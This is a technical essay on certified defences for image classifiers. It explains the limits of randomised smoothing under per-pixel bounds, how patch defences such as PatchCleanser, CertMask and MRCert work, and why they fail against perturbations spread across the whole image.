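Certificates for L2 limits work on much larger networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) certified ImageNet networks with one to two billion parameters by restricting how fast their outputs can change. But a network certified for an L2 limit can still be weak under a per-pixel limit. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an L2 limit of 36/255. Its accuracy was 21.0% under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, which allow an L2 norm about 12 times as large.

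Randomised smoothing gives L2 certificates for any network, however large. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so a clear majority can't suddenly disappear. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, credit Cohen and colleagues with the strongest known L2 guarantee of this kind, published in 2019. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the certified L2 radius is:

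r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a cautious estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts it to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7%, the conversion gives 2 and the radius is 0.5. Because the program estimates p from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%.

### From an L2 radius to a per-pixel limit

If no colour value changes by more than ε, the L2 norm of the perturbation is at most √d · ε. The L2 certificate therefore covers every such perturbation as long as √d · ε ≤ r, or:

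ε ≤ r / √d

For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so a radius of 0.5 certifies a per-pixel limit of about 0.009, or 2.3 levels. For ImageNet, √d is 388, so a radius of 1 certifies only 0.66 of a level. Ordinary image files can't store a change that small, so the per-pixel certificate doesn't cover any altered file.

A simple classifier shows why the vote alone can't justify a larger limit. Suppose the network adds up an image's d colour values and answers "cat" if the total is above a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value typically moves the total by σ√d, while an attacker who lowers every value by ε moves it by εd. If "cat" wins 97.7% of the vote, the total is two noise standard deviations above the threshold, and the attacker can cancel that lead with ε = 2σ/√d, which equals the certified limit r/√d. Another network with the same vote might be much more robust, but the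 certificate has to hold for both because it uses only the vote.

Three papers from 2020 showed that other kinds of noise have the same problem. Blum and colleagues proved that noise that certifies a per-pixel limit for every possible network must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d for nearly all colour values. Kumar and colleagues proved that the largest certifiable limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, or faster, for a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across colour values. Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for any method that uses only the network's outputs on noisy copies.

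The effect is severe for large images. With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.8σ. Certifying the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.46, nearly half the range of a colour value. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet would take a standard deviation of 1.6, which would obscure the picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes certified L-infinity radii as inherently small for theoretical reasons.

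These results assume that the certificate uses only the votes and that the noise doesn't adapt to the image. They don't apply to IBP, which uses the network's parameters. A smoothing method could also use more information about the network than the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) accounted for how fast a network's outputs can change and estimated an L2 certified accuracy closer to the network's accuracy under attack, though the estimate was not an exact guarantee.

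### Certifying that a detector catches attacks

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to guarantee that a detector rejects adversarial images, instead of guaranteeing that the network classifies them correctly. If a small perturbation has changed the network's answer, the altered image must still lie close to the boundary between two classes, where the top class has only a small lead over the next. The detector rejects every image whose lead is too small for the chosen perturbation limit. It therefore also rejects some unaltered images that have small leads.

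The guarantee requires a valid limit on how fast the network's scores can change. For ordinary networks, the detector must estimate this rate near each image, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. In the L2 tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught every successful attack, but only 62% to 80% of them had a formal guarantee. Under L-infinity, it caught 99.5% of attacks at 1.5/255 and all of them at 2/255.

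Zhang and colleagues report that the detector rejects unaltered images (false positives) much more often under L-infinity than under L2. The table orders their results by the largest L2 norm each budget allows.

| Budget | Largest L2 norm | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.05 | 0.05 | 15.6% |
| L2, 0.1 | 0.10 | 29.9% |
| L2, 0.3 | 0.30 | 75.8% |
| L-infinity, 1.5/255 | 0.33 | 80% |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 0.43 | 90.5% |
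| L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 93.6% |

The L-infinity rates are far higher than those for the two smallest L2 budgets, but they fit the same upward trend, so most of the difference seems to come from budget size. Still, a detector that rejects nine in ten ordinary photographs at 2/255 has little practical use, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

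## Why defences against patches miss changes spread over the whole image

Certified defences do much better when the attacker can alter only a small part of the picture. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 has reached only about 40%. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certified 89.1% of the test images against any square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. These patch defences need clean pixels outside the patch, so they don't work against L-infinity attacks, which can change every pixel.

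### Two limits on the same image

In a patch attack, the attacker can give the pixels in one small region any values but can't change anything outside it. If m is an array with 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and p holds the new pixel values, the altered image is:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The defender usually assumes a maximum patch size but doesn't know where the patch will be. An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a real object, whereas an L-infinity attacker normally has to edit the image file.

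The table compares a patch of 32 by 32 pixels with an L-infinity perturbation of 4/255, both on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Measure | Patch | L-infinity perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image changed | 2% | 100% |
| Colour values changed | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Largest possible change to one value | 255 levels | 4 levels |
| Largest possible L1 norm | 3,072 | 2,361 |
| Largest possible L2 norm | 55 | 6.1 |

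The patch reaches these maximums only if every value in the region moves from one end of the scale to the other. If the region starts mid-grey, the L1 norm of the change is at most about 1,536 and the L2 norm about 28. The two attacks can therefore make a similar total change, but the patch confines it to a fiftieth of the image instead of spreading it over every pixel.

### PatchGuard and small receptive fields

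A network's local features are the numbers it computes for each area of an image, and a feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the receptive field is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole image, so a small patch can affect most of the features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet image. The share of local features that pointed to a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network's final answer was wrong 99.9% of the time.

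PatchGuard uses networks with small receptive fields, such as 17 by 17 pixels. A 224-by-224 image has 43,264 positions for a square of that size, and a 32-by-32 patch overlaps at most 2,304 of them, or about 5%. The attacker can affect only the features computed from those squares, so each one has to give unusually strong evidence for the wrong class for the attack to succeed. PatchGuard looks for such features and removes them before adding up the rest.

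Suppose a network adds up evidence from 100 features, and the attacker needs 100 extra points for the wrong class. A patch that reaches five features must add 20 points to each, so a defence that removes those five cancels the attack. An L-infinity perturbation reaches all 100 features and adds only one point to each, so no feature looks unusual, and removing any five leaves 95% of the attack in place.

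### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser works with any classifier because it covers parts of the image instead of changing the network. In its standard setting for a 32-by-32 patch, it uses 36 square masks, each 64 by 64 pixels. They overlap enough that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is. The program then takes up to three steps:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 masked copies. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
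2. If they disagree, it examines each minority answer. It keeps the mask that produced the answer and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all these copies give the same minority answer, the program returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask used twice. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations to check. Xiang and colleagues proved that if the network is correct on all of them, no patch within the assumed size can change PatchCleanser's answer.

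The proof covers the three steps in order. In the first step, at least one mask hides the whole patch and gives the correct answer, so if all the answers agree, they are correct. In the second, one of the added masks hides the patch and gives the correct answer, which contradicts any wrong minority answer and makes it fail the test. In the third, the majority answer must be correct. If it were wrong, the correct answer from the mask that hid the patch would be in the minority and would already have passed the second step.

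PatchCleanser, with a vision transformer as the classifier, had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. The best version of PatchGuard had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy.

An L-infinity attack can defeat PatchCleanser at its first step, which classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. One mask hides only 8.2% of the image, and two hide at most 16.3%, so most of the perturbation remains in every copy. If the classifier assigns the same wrong label to all 36 copies, PatchCleanser returns that label. The clean image may still pass all 666 checks, but the proof no longer applies because no mask hides every changed pixel.

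An attacker who knows about the masks can use PGD to raise the average loss over all 36 masked copies. Fooling all the copies is harder than fooling one, but changes of a single intensity level can be enough to fool an ordinary network, so the attacker can make much larger changes to fool them all.

Larger masks would hide more of the perturbation, but also more of the picture. When Xiang and colleagues configured PatchCleanser to defend against patches of 192 by 192 pixels, its clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

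### CertMask and MRCert

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the two rounds with a single round of overlapping masks. In the main experiments, exactly six masks cover each possible patch position. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the program returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image.

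That figure is less well proven than PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that the voting rule then gives the right answer. A patch could leave seven copies with the correct label and all the others with the same wrong one. No label would then appear exactly six times, and the program would return the wrong majority label. The claimed gain in speed is also doubtful in this setting. By the paper's formula, CertMask needs 1,176 masks for a 32-by-32 patch, compared with 36 in PatchCleanser's first round.

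PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test images with known labels, whereas a system in use may receive images that already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that can also certify its answers on patched images. The method certifies the network's original answer if no combination of three masks changes it. Otherwise, it searches for a mask that, once applied, gives an answer that stays the same when any three others are added, which suggests that the first mask has removed the patch.

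| Patch on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, clean images | Clean images whose patched versions are also all certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 by 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with real patches. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the 16-by-16 patches that fooled the underlying network, while a faster successor to PatchCleanser certified none.

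The guarantee assumes that every input is a clean image, with or without a patch added, so it doesn't cover L-infinity adversarial images. If such an image gets the same wrong label under every combination of three masks, MRCert will certify that label. PatchCleanser could return the same wrong label, but it wouldn't mark the label as safe.

CertMask's masks also leave most of an L-infinity perturbation in place, because each covers less than 5% of the image. The main evaluations of PatchCleanser, CertMask and MRCert tested only patches. Direct measurements of certified patch defences under whole-image L-infinity attacks are hard to find, so the conclusion that these defences fail is based on how they work.

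### Voting on strips of the image

*Derandomised smoothing* has the network classify many copies of an image, each with only one strip or block visible, and takes a vote. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reported a certified accuracy of about 14% on ImageNet with this method, and a clean accuracy of 44%.

In *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) require the winning class to lead the runner-up by at least 2Δ votes for a certificate, where Δ is the largest number of copies a patch can touch. The margin is 2Δ because each touched copy can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up.

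An image 224 pixels wide has 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, if strips can wrap around its edges. A 32-pixel patch touches at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 of them, so the winning class needs a lead of 102 votes. An L-infinity perturbation touches all 224 strips, which raises the required lead to 448 votes, more than the 224 available. Yang and colleagues calculate that certificates based on strips can't cover a patch wider than half the image, and certificates based on blocks can't cover one larger than half its area.

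### Filters that look for contrast

Other defences try to find the patch and erase it. Local gradient smoothing darkens pixels where neighbouring values change sharply, as they often do in patches. Digital watermarking calculates how strongly each pixel affects the network's loss and blanks out areas where many pixels have a large effect.

Both defences were weak even against patches. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary attacks with attacks that took the filter into account.

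| Filter and patch size | Accuracy under the ordinary attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing, 42 by 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing, 60 by 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking, 42 by 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking, 60 by 60 | 45% | 5% |

The attackers could place the patch only in a corner of the image, so a patch elsewhere might have lowered accuracy further.

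These filters have less to detect in an L-infinity perturbation. A patch can put a black pixel next to a white one, a difference of 255 levels, but an attack limited to 4 levels per pixel can change the difference between two neighbouring pixels by at most 8. A smoothing filter that removed such small differences would also erase much of the natural texture in grass or fur. Digital watermarking relies on finding a concentrated area of influence, but an L-infinity attack can use small contributions from every part of the picture.

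### Patches with a cap on each pixel

Some attacks change only one region of the image and also limit how much each value there can change. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tested one such attack against six patch defences. The attack used PGD on a region of 84 by 84 pixels, 14% of the image, with a limit of 16/255. The table compares it with an established patch attack that has no per-pixel limit. An attack counted as successful if ResNet-50 still classified the image as "toaster", the chosen wrong answer, after the defence had processed it.

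| Defence | How it works | Success without a cap | Success with a 16/255 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Finds areas of unusual complexity and fills them in | 46.8% | 68.2% |
| Jujutsu | Finds areas with a strong influence and repaints them | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| SAC | Uses a trained network to outline the patch | 2.7% | 11.6% |
| Digital watermarking | Blanks out areas with a strong influence | 1.4% | 79.0% |
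| DIFFender | Finds and restores the area with an image generator | 35.5% | 95.7% |
| DiffPAD | Finds and repaints the area with an image generator | 33.2% | 92.1% |

The capped attack did better against every defence, although the uncapped attack could also have produced any of the capped patches. Without the cap, the attack produced a conspicuous patch. Dutta and Zhang's own attack, IAP, fits its changes to the picture's texture instead of capping them, and it succeeded between 78.6% and 100% of the time. The success of these defences therefore depends on how much the region stands out, and a cap is only one way to make it less conspicuous.

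Of the results discussed here, these come closest to measuring how patch defences perform under L-infinity attack. They still understate the problem in one respect, because the changes all lie inside a single square that a defence could in principle find, while an attack on the whole image has no such square.

People could still see the patch despite the cap. In a test where 28 viewers saw the original and altered images side by side, they identified 94.5% of the capped patches but only 4.2% of IAP's. All the viewers had a background in machine learning, so other people might notice fewer.

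A certificate against patches still covers a patch whose pixel changes are capped, because it holds for any pixel values inside a region that fits within the assumed size. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for 112 by 112, so its certified accuracy for an 84-by-84 region should lie between the two.

Defences against L-infinity attacks also apply to patches with capped pixel changes, if the cap is within the defence's limit. For a network trained or certified at 4/255, a patch capped at 4/255 is easier to resist than changes across the whole image with the same cap, but a cap of 16/255 is outside its range. Detectors can also learn from capped patches. *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)* (2023) trained a detector on PGD attacks in randomly placed squares covering less than 2% of the image.

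### L-infinity training against patches

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether networks trained to resist small changes across the whole image also resist patches, using photographs of faces and traffic signs. They raised the L-infinity limit in stages during training, from 4 to 16 intensity levels. They also trained networks on images containing an adversarial rectangle. To make each one, they found the position where a plain grey rectangle raised the loss most, then ran PGD inside it.

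The table gives accuracy under patches of different sizes, as shares of the image. Wu and colleagues chose the best settings for each method.

| Images and training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% |
| Faces, L-infinity | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| Faces, rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% |
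| Signs, ordinary | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 40.7% | 33.1% |
| Signs, L-infinity | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 66.1% | 51.1% |
| Signs, rectangles of 7 by 7 pixels | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 72.3% |

L-infinity training helped at every patch size on traffic signs, but on faces it made the network much more vulnerable to small patches and less vulnerable to large ones. Training on rectangles gave the highest accuracy at every patch size in the table, although it lowered accuracy on signs without a patch.

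The L-infinity training did make the face network more resistant to small changes across the whole image. Under a whole-image attack of 8 levels, the ordinary network misclassified every picture, while the one trained at up to 16 levels classified 73.6% correctly. But a patch can change a pixel by far more than 16 levels. Wu and colleagues also attribute the network's weakness against the physical attack to the mismatch between that attack and the one used in training.

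Sticker attacks on stop signs gave a similar result. Under the strongest attack, the ordinary network was 25% accurate, the L-infinity-trained network was 42.5% accurate, and a network trained on rectangles was 90.5% accurate. The test used only 40 signs, so each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points.

All these figures measure accuracy against particular attacks. In the patch tests, the researchers designed each patch to work on many images and placed it at random, so a patch designed for one image and placed where it is most effective would probably lower accuracy further.

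### Certifying patches with intervals

Chiang and colleagues adapted interval bound propagation to patches by changing only the input intervals. Every pixel value inside the patch can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and every value outside it stays fixed.

The program has to repeat the calculation for every patch position and use the worst result. A 5-by-5 patch has 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, while a 32-by-32 patch has 37,249 in a 224-by-224 image. To save time during training, the researchers checked only a few positions per image, chosen at random or by a second network that predicted which would be worst. They checked every position for the final certificates.

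In the PatchCleanser paper's comparison, Chiang and colleagues' method certified 51.9% of CIFAR-10 images against patches covering 0.4% of the image and 30.8% against patches covering 2.4%. Chiang and colleagues wrote that the method "is unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

The same network can have certificates against both patches and L-infinity perturbations, but one doesn't imply the other. The patch calculation treats pixels outside the patch as fixed, so the proof doesn't cover a change of even one intensity level there. The L-infinity calculation allows small changes everywhere, but none as large as those in a patch.

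### Defences that divide every image into pieces

Image quilting replaces each small piece of an image with a similar piece from a collection of clean photographs, so the final picture contains no pixels taken directly from the attacker's image. Because it treats the whole image instead of looking for a suspicious region, it is better suited than a mask to defending against L-infinity attacks.

The attacker still influences which clean pieces the program chooses. A small change can make a different piece the closest match, and together these choices can lead the network to a wrong answer. Selecting pieces this way also causes gradient masking. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated image quilting with attacks adapted to it.

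Vision transformers also divide images into pieces, often called patches, but for a different reason. A common version cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and then combines information from all the tokens. An adversarial patch of 32 by 32 pixels overlaps at most nine of these squares, while an L-infinity perturbation changes all 196, and cutting up the image removes none of it.

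The design does help with patch defences that hide parts of the image. Yang and colleagues describe how vision transformers made derandomised smoothing faster and more accurate. Three versions listed by Zhou and colleagues had certified accuracies of 38% to 41% on ImageNet for 32-by-32 patches, compared with about 14% for the original method. The extra accuracy still depends on most of the strips being clean.

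### Covering both threats

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) trained networks by repeatedly searching for a single perturbation that fooled the network on many images and adding it to the training data. This improved robustness to such perturbations under an L-infinity limit and, in a separate experiment, to patches. The two experiments don't show that one network can resist both. An attacker who designs a new perturbation for each image is also harder to stop than one who has to reuse the same perturbation.

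In April 2026, *The Unseen Adversaries* reported that no earlier research had dealt with patches and noise together. Its defence covers patches and natural noise, such as random errors from a camera, but the paper leaves adversarial perturbations for future work. Natural noise is a much easier test, because nobody has chosen its signs to mislead the network.

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so a defender could combine it with a network trained against L-infinity attacks. The patch certificate would still hold for every clean image that passed the two-mask check. If the network also classified all 36 masked copies correctly despite the perturbation, PatchCleanser would return the correct label at its first step. But this protection against L-infinity attacks would come from training and have no proof behind it, and the network would start with a lower clean accuracy.

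The two-mask proof could be extended to cover both attacks at once. A verifier would have to prove, for each of the 666 mask combinations, that no perturbation within the per-pixel limit changes the network's answer. At least one mask would hide the patch, and the small changes left outside it could not alter the result. Interval bounds could also cover both attacks, with intervals from 0 to 1 for pixels inside the patch and narrow ones everywhere else.

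Either proof would have to overcome the weaknesses of existing L-infinity certificates. A defence certified against both attacks must also withstand the L-infinity attack alone, so its certified accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under that attack.
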